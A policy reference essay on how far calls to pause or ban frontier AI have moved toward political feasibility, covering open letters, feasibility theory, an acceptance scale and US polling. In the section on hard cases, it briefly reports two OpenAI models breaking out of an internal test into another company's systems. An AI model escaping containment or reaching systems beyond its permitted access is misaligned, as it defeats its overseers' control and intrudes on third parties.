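# How far calls to halt frontier AI have moved toward political feasibility

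## What has been proposed since 2023, from six-month pauses to permanent bans

Since March 2023, scientists, campaign groups and, more recently, legislators have asked companies and governments to stop, or at least slow, the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The best-known proposal would have paused new training runs at a few companies for six months. Others would ban a whole class of AI until the world meets conditions that it may never meet.

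Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but a rule barring anything more capable than GPT-4 would now affect many everyday products. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, and several leading companies have said they aim to build it.

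People who want a halt argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, which could at worst lead to human extinction. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so they think only a halt that binds everyone would work. Opponents reply that it would restrain only those who comply. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. A halt would also delay AI's benefits for medicine and science, and some opponents fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Others fear how a halt would be policed. At a DealBook conference panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak described a training ban as "an exhaustive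 surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The labs were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

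According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), models already on the market could stay there and most AI research could continue during the pause. The organisers suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power. They also conceded that the governance work they had in mind would take longer than six months.

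The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, but these early counts are somewhat uncertain because someone had leaked the text early and pranksters had added false names. The labs did not pause, and governments did not step in. Elon Musk, who had signed, later founded the AI lab xAI, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* notes. The institute had argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which was a fair defence of a six-month pause but doesn't support a longer one.

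Two months later, a very different group signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It had over 300 signatories on the day of publication, 30 May 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with leading scientists from the United States and China, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. This time the organisers checked names by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

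Those who signed the sentence endorsed a ranking of risks without asking anyone to stop anything, and the organisers mainly wanted to make the gravest of those risks easier to discuss. By October 2023 the Future of Life Institute was itself asking for more conventional measures. With the youth group Encode Justice, it published a letter under the title of AI licensing that sought three specific US policies, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

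The Future of Life Institute returned to prohibition with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg covered on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Weaker AI would stay legal. The preamble refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most". A law that used "most" would take effect earlier, perhaps by years.

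The 2025 coalition was politically wider than either of the earlier ones. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. People Matters quoted several AI executives, including Musk, on how near superintelligence was, and noted that none of them had signed. The counter on the statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while the institute's list of letters shows 134,015.

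Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's executive director, told reporters that the statement should give people "social permission" to discuss the subject, and others took up its wording. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, reproduces a March 2026 declaration that repeats the prohibition and both its conditions, among many other demands. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 there were bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI.

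### The calls of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) carries the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They worry that AI will soon automate AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They want the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier", but they do not ask for anyone to use those tools yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

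Many people still understood the employees to be calling for a slowdown. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, said the staff had urged Washington to slow AI development. In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, with public support from Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that distrusts all three men, described this as a call for a "pause" in its *Statement* (2026).

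Other campaigners sought narrower restrictions. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The Future of Life Institute made a similar request that week in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which called on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, recursive self-improvement in particular, and to license the rest. The institute, which had first called for a general six-month pause, was now asking mainly for permits, legal liability and one targeted halt.

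Five days later, on 29 September, a different part of civil society called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying, selling and financing frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints the text. More than 60 organisations and experts backed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Many of them work on labour, privacy or free expression, and they cite fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs as well as extinction.

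### Sorting the demands

In this section, "halt" means any pause, moratorium or ban on developing AI. A pause is a halt that its backers intend to be temporary, usually with a stated length. A conditional moratorium begins or ends when a stated condition is met, such as a regulator starting work or a test revealing a danger. A ban on superintelligence is a lasting prohibition on AI above a defined level of capability that leaves weaker AI legal.

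A data center moratorium would limit AI indirectly, by stopping construction of the facilities that train and run it. Companies could keep training in existing facilities or build in another country. People can also support a moratorium because of their electricity bills, without having any opinion about superintelligence.

Pacing means legal or voluntary limits on how fast capabilities grow while development continues, so it is not a halt. One example is the creators' pledge on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

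| Call | What would stop | Until when | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI labs, or governments if the labs fail to |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | Nobody named |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing for now | No date | US government, with other countries |
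| Aguirre, September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement | No end stated | Every country |
| Media Rights Agenda and co-signers, September 2026 | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | Five conditions | Governments, companies and investors |

The heads of AI companies have mostly signed statements that would not stop any AI development. They signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Amodei signed the request for pacing tools in 2026. Musk is the obvious exception because he signed the pause letter, but he did so before xAI was competing with the other AI companies.

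### Two hard cases

In June 2026, US export controls had an effect close to a ban on offering a dangerous model, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The measure covered two named models from one company, and frontier development continued, so it was not a halt. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same summer, although officials made it delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers.

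A power to block releases could grow into a moratorium. If a law forbids every model above some threshold until an official approves it, an official who never approves anything has imposed a moratorium without announcing it. Aguirre's licences come close to this, because companies would need one before development as well as before release. The stage at which the power applies also matters for safety. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a power to block releases would not have applied to it.

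A pause "until proven safe" is harder to classify as temporary or permanent, because its length depends on what counts as proof and who decides. The 2025 statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how much public buy-in is required. Without those criteria, a company might declare a consensus next year, or a minority of scientists might keep denying one for decades.

Even the statement's supporters disagree about what it proposes. In Hardin's press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. In the same release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety called it a "moratorium", and the blogger thezvi described it as temporary in the title of *New Statement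 Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Whether readers see a pause or a permanent ban will depend on whether they think safe superintelligence is a few years of research away or impossible. The statement proposes a conditional moratorium with the scope of a ban on superintelligence.

Legislators mostly have the power to end the September 2026 moratorium, since they could write conditions such as independent certification, incident disclosure and executive liability into law within a few years. But one of the five conditions is a ban on systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and that ban would remain after the moratorium ended.

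### Why the demands do not add up

Survey results can easily blur the difference between a conditional halt and a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a poll of 2,000 US adults. Its headline figure of 64% combines people who would wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe with people who would never allow it. The press release for the superintelligence statement repeated the figure but mentioned only waiting for proof of safety. For "expert-level" AI, the institute reports the two groups separately: 40% would halt development until developers can show it is safe, and 17% would ban it permanently.

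The same poll found that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 37% of respondents supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and regulation afterwards, or they may just have wanted some kind of action. Either way, adding the two results would count them twice.

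Open letters have the same problem, and their demands also differ in strength. Someone who wants superintelligence banned will usually accept pacing as a start, but the 1,171 employees who asked for pacing tools did not ask for a ban. Adding up all the signatures gives, at best, a rough measure of support for the mildest demand. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, founded xAI, did not sign the superintelligence statement in 2025 and endorsed Amodei's slowdown in 2026. A tally of support for "a pause" could count him twice, although he owns a company that builds frontier AI.

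## What political feasibility means and how to measure it

A policy is politically feasible if the actors whose consent it needs could adopt it and keep it in force, given their interests and institutions. For a US law, those actors normally include both chambers of Congress, the president and the agency that has to enforce it. An international halt would also need the consent of China's government. Even an accurate count of supporters would not show whether a halt is feasible.

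Political feasibility is separate from desirability, so a halt could be wise and still have no prospect of passing. People who mainly want to pass something can always ask for less. *Designing Politically Feasible Solutions* lists three questions for judging a proposal, one of which is how one would design it purely to maximise its chances of adoption and implementation. For frontier AI, such a proposal might look a lot like *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories asked for tools without requiring anyone to use them yet.

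Technical enforceability is also different from political feasibility. Engineers can work out whether inspectors would detect a secret training run, but a legislature can pass a law that nobody can enforce. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) puts technology under "resource feasibility", separate from human motivation and institutions, but stresses that all of them interact. For example, a senator who thinks companies could hide their training has a good reason to vote no, while enforcement strict enough to catch them might lose other votes because it would need the kind of surveillance that Hodak objected to.

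### Feasible for whom?

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) proposes two tests. Under the yes-or-no test, a policy is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature. The graded test compares policies by how likely they are to succeed if an agent tries to carry them out, given soft constraints. These make success harder but not impossible, and are usually economic systems, entrenched institutions or culture.

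*Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) expresses both tests as conditional probabilities. An outcome O passes the yes-or-no test if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0. Its graded feasibility is P(O | max A), where max A is the available action that gives O its best chance. A halt passes the yes-or-no test because no law of nature prevents a government from forbidding large training runs. Almost every other political proposal passes too, and Lawford-Smith thinks the yes-or-no view makes feasibility "all but useless" in politics. The graded test is needed to compare the feasibility of a six-month pause with that of a permanent ban.

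The phrase "if the agent tries" matters because people may be able to do something but unwilling to do it. The philosopher David Estlund's example, which Carey discusses in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (2025), is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss. It's easy, but you will almost certainly never do it. Estlund doesn't want to call such things infeasible, because then people could escape any duty by being unwilling to perform it. Carey accepts this when the aim is to assign blame, but argues that people planning a campaign need to know the actual probability, which depends partly on willingness. If activists against the death penalty know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity, they would be irresponsible to ignore this when planning.

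On Lawford-Smith's account, other people's unwillingness makes an action less feasible for an agent, but the agent's own unwillingness does not. Letting North Koreans leave is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, even if he doesn't want to do it. Similarly, stopping frontier training in the United States is quite feasible for a president and a congressional majority acting together, but much less feasible for the Future of Life Institute, which has to persuade them. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a halt is "realistic". The measure used here is feasibility for campaigners, so legislators' unwillingness counts as an obstacle.

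A worldwide halt is also harder to call feasible because it requires countries to act together. Lawford-Smith does not call global carbon neutrality feasible just because every country could take steps toward it and the world would get there if they all did. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a whole vineyard because it has a way of deciding and acting together, which separate individuals lack. By the same reasoning, the ability of the United States and China to each stop training is little evidence that a joint halt is feasible unless they have some procedure for agreeing on one.

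To be feasible, a policy must also be able to last as long as intended. That is harder for a ban on superintelligence, which might have to survive a dozen elections, than for a six-month pause. The likelihood of a policy happening by a given date also depends on whether someone powerful pushes for it. If nobody does, even a policy that would probably succeed with such support may never happen.

### Kingdon's three streams

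The political scientist John Kingdon studied how ideas become policy, using US federal decisions on health and transport. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes the model in his 1984 book as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, often after a sudden, visible event (a "focusing event") that puts a problem on the agenda. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions and "soften" them, changing the details until colleagues find them technically workable and acceptable. The politics stream covers whether policymakers have the motive and opportunity to act, which depends on the national mood, interest groups and changes of government.

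Major change needs all three streams to come together during a brief window. Policy entrepreneurs, whom Kingdon compared to surfers waiting for a big wave, prepare solutions in advance and then look for a problem to attach them to. They can help join the streams but can't create the conditions for change.

On this account, an AI incident that makes every front page achieves little by itself. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, note that attention can shift dramatically while policy stays the same until people are both willing and able to solve the problem. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that policymakers have limited capacity and competing demands, and that policy windows can close before any workable solution has enough evidence behind it. A campaign for a halt could have public alarm and a friendly government and still fail because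 nobody had written a usable definition of superintelligence.

Kingdon's model is more useful for deciding what evidence to look for than for scoring feasibility. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found that only 334 of 3,459 articles citing the model from 2014 to 2022 clearly applied it. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers do not define or measure its main concepts consistently. Cairney and Jones attribute much of the model's popularity to how little researchers have to learn before using it. Still, the model gives a reason to track several kinds of evidence about a halt separately, because press coverage mostly bears on the problem stream, bills on the policy stream, and polls and party platforms on the politics stream.

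### The Overton window

Commentators on AI policy more often talk about the Overton window, the range of policies that others will take seriously if a politician backs them at a given time. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to his colleague Lehman (2009), Overton arranged the possible policies on a subject from less free to more free and observed that only a group of neighbouring policies was politically acceptable at any time. In education, hardly any politician wants to abolish public funding or force every child into a state school, so the acceptable policies lie between those extremes. Lehman named the idea and built a presentation around it after Overton died in 2003.

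In this original version of the Overton window, politicians mostly follow the window's shifts. Lehman calls a politician who moves the window "a rare and special case", because social movements and changing norms usually move it first. The window can also move back. Prohibition was once federal law in the United States and now has virtually no political support.

In a later, tactical version of the Overton window, activists demand something extreme to make a milder demand look moderate. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this a "mutant" strain and argues that it often backfires. It says that calls to "abolish the police" did not make modest police reform look safer, and that Democratic leaders came to avoid the subject. But it also acknowledges that Bernie Sanders's campaign for single-payer health care made Joe Biden's plan seem fairly moderate. A demand to ban superintelligence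 could likewise make licensing look reasonable, or it could make anyone worried about AI look like a crank, and the theory can't predict which.

A serious weakness of the Overton window is that it is very easy to apply after the fact. Whether a politician who backs a radical policy wins or loses, the result can be explained by saying that the window did or didn't move. The New Republic points out that Overton never wrote the idea down, and that pundits used it to explain Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Brexit alike. The magazine also questions whether a polarised country has a single window. Calls to halt AI are also hard to place on the window's scale from less government to more, since both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed a statement on superintelligence.

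Few researchers have made the window measurable. *Donald Trump's Politics in the "Overton Window"* (2025) describes it as rarely discussed in political science and media studies, and *POW* (2025), which maps the political views that language models will express, leaves standardised measures of the window's edges to future work. One promising approach is to track strong opposition instead of average support. *Increasing the acceptability of ...* (2024), a working paper on carbon taxes, found a considerable drop in strong opposition and suggested reading it as a shift in the window. Another approach is to measure how much support a party loses by taking an extreme position. In *Discounting extreme positions*, a Spanish survey experiment, Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025) found that voters discounted some extreme far-right statements against LGBTQ+ people, but not the party's embrace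 of authoritarian history. They argue that a party loses less support for extreme positions once voters see it as normal. If that holds for AI, some politicians may lose much less support than others by endorsing a halt.

### An eight-stage scale of acceptance

The acceptance scale below was created for this reference. Its stages depend on events that leave a dated public record, so people who disagree about AI should usually be able to agree on which stage applies.

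| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only people outside politics voice the idea |
| 1 | Named experts argue for it in major media |
| 2 | A sitting legislator endorses it |
| 3 | A legislator introduces a bill with published text |
| 4 | Sponsors from more than one party back it, or a committee holds a hearing or vote |
| 5 | A party leadership, platform or government adopts it |
| 6 | One chamber passes it, or an executive orders it |
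| 7 | The rule is in force |

Each proposal needs its own score in each country. A data center moratorium at stage 6 in one place would not raise the score of a ban on superintelligence there. The score is the highest stage the proposal currently holds, and it helps to also note the highest stage it has ever held.

The acceptance scale resembles an older one by the conservative writer Josh Treviño. *Looking through the Overton window* (Stone, 2026) lists his steps as unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. "Sensible" leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment. "Popular" was left out of the acceptance scale on purpose, because governments adopt unpopular policies and ignore popular ones. Some of the scale's stages are still rather coarse. Stage 4, for example, covers both a bill with one co-sponsor from another party and a bill that has won a committee vote.

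### What the evidence can show, and how it misleads

Polls show whether voters would tolerate a policy, which is close to what Overton had in mind. Public opinion can be far ahead of policy or well behind it. Stone reports that 76% of Britons want the railways in the public sector, but the government has only begun to return them piecemeal. Tony Blair's government made the Bank of England independent without a manifesto promise, and only 30% now want that reversed, though some of the public's acceptance may have come after the decision. Polls mislead most when people have barely thought about the subject, because their answers then change with the wording and reveal little about salience, meaning how much an issue matters to them compared with others, especially when they vote.

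A bill is firmer evidence because someone has had to write definitions and put their name to them. But a single legislator can often introduce a bill, so one at stage 3 mainly shows its sponsor's views. Counting bills can exaggerate progress when sponsors reintroduce the same text or file it in both chambers, and most bills never become law. Drafting also takes months, so a capability threshold can be out of date before a committee reads the bill.

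Party platforms show what leaders think they can safely promise. Parties usually write them for elections, so a platform can be years out of date, and a phrase such as "responsible AI" can appeal to people who want opposite things. The Bank of England case shows the risk of reading too much into what a platform omits.

Press coverage reacts fastest, often within hours of an incident, and can fade just as quickly. It measures attention, much of which is hostile. Slow Boring describes how Minneapolis pledged to dismantle its police department at the height of the "abolish the police" debate, an effort that then collapsed. Counting articles at that moment would have suggested that the idea was on its way to becoming policy. Headlines can also distort what people asked for, as CNN's did with *Pacing the Frontier*.

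Statements by AI companies are useful evidence because these companies have money, expertise and access to officials, and could do a lot to block a halt. Their positions can change quickly with their place in the race. A company risks almost nothing by supporting a halt that depends on every rival and China agreeing first, and a company that is behind may gain from stopping the leader's progress. A better test of support is whether a company backs a particular bill that would bind it next year. Statements by employees are separate evidence, since employees may want limits that their employer lobbies against.

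### A tobacco ban that rose and fell

New Zealand's attempt to end smoking shows how a policy can move up the scale and back down. Its central measure was a lifetime ban on selling tobacco to anyone born after 1 January 2009, which would in effect raise the legal age every year. Public health researchers had proposed laws of this kind years earlier, which is stage 1. Jacinda Ardern's Labour government then adopted the policy, and Parliament passed it in late 2022. Scoop's *Thousands Of Lives And Billions Of Dollars To Be Saved* quotes the responsible minister, Ayesha Verrall, saying the day would "go down in history".

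The policy reached stage 5 before stage 3, because a government in a parliamentary system normally settles on a policy before it publishes a bill. New Zealand's Parliament also has only one chamber, so a single vote took the bill through stage 6 and almost into law. The order of the stages fits the US Congress better. A score of 5 indicates greater feasibility where the government controls the legislature.

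The policy never reached stage 7. The law would also have cut nicotine levels and the number of shops selling tobacco, and its three main measures were to take effect in 2024, 2025 and 2027, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill*. A new coalition included their repeal in its plan for its first 100 days. Parliament passed the repeal under urgency on 28 February 2024, as RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024) reported, and it received assent on 5 March.

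PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reviewed ten smoking and vaping laws passed between 2003 and 2024 and found that all except the repeal tightened the rules. Anyone extending that trend in 2022 would have expected more restrictions.

Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, fought the repeal in Parliament, so on a literal reading the policy fell only from stage 6 to stage 5. In practice, it had no chance of becoming law again under that government. A score of 5 therefore needs a note on whether the party supporting the policy is in power.

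Britain passed a similar ban, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to RCPCH's *Creating a smokefree generation*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ASH's *The Tobacco and Vapes Act*, so in early December 2026 it is still at stage 6, the stage at which New Zealand's measures were repealed. Opponents can undo a law more easily before it takes effect, because nobody has yet had to adapt to it. If Congress passed a halt that gave AI companies two years to prepare, at least one congressional election would fall within that time.

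### When policies skip stages

Kingdon rejected the idea that policy moves through a neat sequence, and crises provide the strongest evidence against any staged scale. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe long periods of stability broken by sudden change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In some of their cases, as Cairney and Jones explain, a surge of attention brings radical change without the slow softening Kingdon described, because the decision moves to officials less committed to the existing policy. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that an executive can restrict particular AI models without a new bill from Congress. Courts can also bypass the usual route. Slow Boring credits a "savvy litigation strategy" with helping to make same-sex marriage the law in the United States, and the scale has no stage for litigation before the rule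 is in force.

So a proposal's stage is a poor measure of how close it is to adoption. A proposal at stage 3 is not halfway to stage 6, the average of several scores is meaningless, and a proposal's pace so far doesn't show when it will be adopted. A low score is fairly good evidence that legislators won't pass a halt in ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence about what they would do in the month after an AI disaster.

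The lower stages still matter because officials in a crisis tend to use proposals that already exist. A bill stalled in committee with no prospect of a vote contains definitions and penalties that a government could copy within days. If nobody has written such a bill, the government may use powers designed for something else, such as export controls.

Skipping stages may also make a halt easier to undo. Lehman argues that the most durable policies rest on strong social movements, and a halt imposed by emergency order might rest only on the emergency. The export controls lasted only weeks. But going through every stage doesn't guarantee that a policy will last either. New Zealand's tobacco law followed two decades of tightening rules and had the support of the government and a parliamentary majority, but it lasted about fifteen months.

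## Public support: its level, its trend and how firm it is

Most Americans worry about AI, think it is developing too fast and say they would support a pause. Far fewer choose a halt when pollsters offer strict safety rules as the alternative. Headlines usually report only one of these findings, but legislators need both to judge what voters would tolerate.

Headlines also tend to merge four different attitudes: concern about AI, the belief that it is moving too fast, support for a pause and support for a ban. Only the last two are support for a halt. Concern doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not want the government to do anything about it. In an April 2026 memo, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) listed a Fox News poll as "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development", under a heading about Americans demanding stronger regulation. *Voters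 say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters had to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wants companies to be careful could easily oppose making them stop.

### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

The best evidence of a trend comes from polls that repeat the same question every year. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The next two readings were 51% and 50%, and in June 2026 it was 52% again. Almost all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT's release, which was also the year of the pause letter. The share has hardly changed since then, although AI has become far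 more capable.

Other polls show more change over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, which is about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In the Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Overall, concern has probably grown a little since 2023, mostly among young adults.

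Greater use of AI has not much reduced public concern about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who have never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026. Concern did not fall in either the Pew or the Gallup series over that period.

Levels are much less reliable than trends, because they depend heavily on the question. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), that 48% expected more good than harm from AI. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had put the figure at 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss thought might bring hostile machines to mind. It also offered fewer answers, and 46% of respondents chose equal amounts of good and harm.

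Whether younger or older people worry more about AI depends on which worry a pollster asks about. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that in June 2026, 73% of older likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI's growth, compared with 41% of younger ones. The polls were three years apart, but a reversal this large probably has more to do with the different questions than with the passage of time.

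### Most people think AI is moving too fast

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

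In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same majority, 63%. A YouGov poll for The Economist in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The three pollsters asked slightly different questions, so it is unclear from these numbers whether opinion moved during the year.

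It is harder to say whether support for slowing AI down has grown since 2023. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing down in the AI Policy Institute's first poll, which YouGov carried out that summer. But AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of that year's polls, also lists one by the firm Public First in which only 33% wanted to slow down. In that poll, 39% chose the option of continuing development at about the same pace. The institute's question asked people to choose between slowing down and developing AI more quickly, with no such middle answer.

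In 2026, Pew and AP-NORC each found more than 60% calling the pace of AI "too fast", even though both offered a middle answer. That is much higher than the 33% who had earlier told Public First that "we should slow", but the questions differ, and people complain about the pace more readily than they endorse something closer to a policy. Nobody seems to have repeated the Public First question, so it is unclear whether support for slowing AI has risen.

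### A pause had a majority within two weeks of the letter

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 US adults about it. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

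The question included the fears raised in the letter but not its critics' arguments, so YouGov ran an experiment the following week. It randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. Among those shown no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. Support was 61% with the original wording and 60% with a version that added the critics' arguments. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

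That conclusion is a bit stronger than the experiment allows. Only about 333 people saw each version, so a gap between two versions would have to reach seven or eight points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two polls is more telling. The same wording got 69% support in the first and 61% in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The second poll covered only citizens, the letter was no longer fresh news, and respondents had already answered questions about what might end humanity, with AI as one of nine possible causes. The context of the question apparently affected support more than the arguments in it did.

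Elsey and Moss tried a more neutral version in the same month. They attributed the call to "some" technology leaders, gave the opposing view of others and included a neutral option. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. A 2023 AI Policy Institute poll on a "legally enforced pause", listed by AI Impacts, found 49% in favour and 25% against. The polls differed in other ways too, but the lower figure may mean that some people like the idea of a pause more than that of the government imposing one.

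By 2025 pollsters were asking about longer halts. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed that July and August favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% were against it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll that autumn, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

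Neither figure shows that support has risen. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause and gave no opposing view, so the fairest comparison is with YouGov's original wording, which got 69% and then 61% support in April 2023. Verasight's 67% falls between them. No later poll appears to have repeated the 2023 questions word for word, and there is no recent figure to compare with the 51% that Elsey and Moss found under balanced conditions.

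A six-month pause is a smaller demand than a pause until regulators are ready or until somebody proves that AI is safe. If the larger demand now gets the same support that the smaller one got in 2023, people may have become more willing to stop AI. That inference requires respondents to notice the difference, and many probably notice only the word "pause" when they spend a few seconds on each question.

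Strong opposition to a pause has stayed very low, at 4% of adults in YouGov's first poll and 5% in Verasight's. The working paper on carbon taxes suggested that a drop in strong opposition is a sign that the Overton window has moved. Strong opposition to a pause had hardly any room to drop, so by that measure a pause was inside the window for the general public almost as soon as anyone proposed it.

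### Support for a permanent ban is much smaller

Few polls have measured support for a permanent ban on its own. The clearest figure comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by Bryson Gillette, the survey firm that polled for the Future of Life Institute. In that survey, 30% of adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed. The institute's headline figure of 64% also includes the roughly 34% who would wait for proof of safety.

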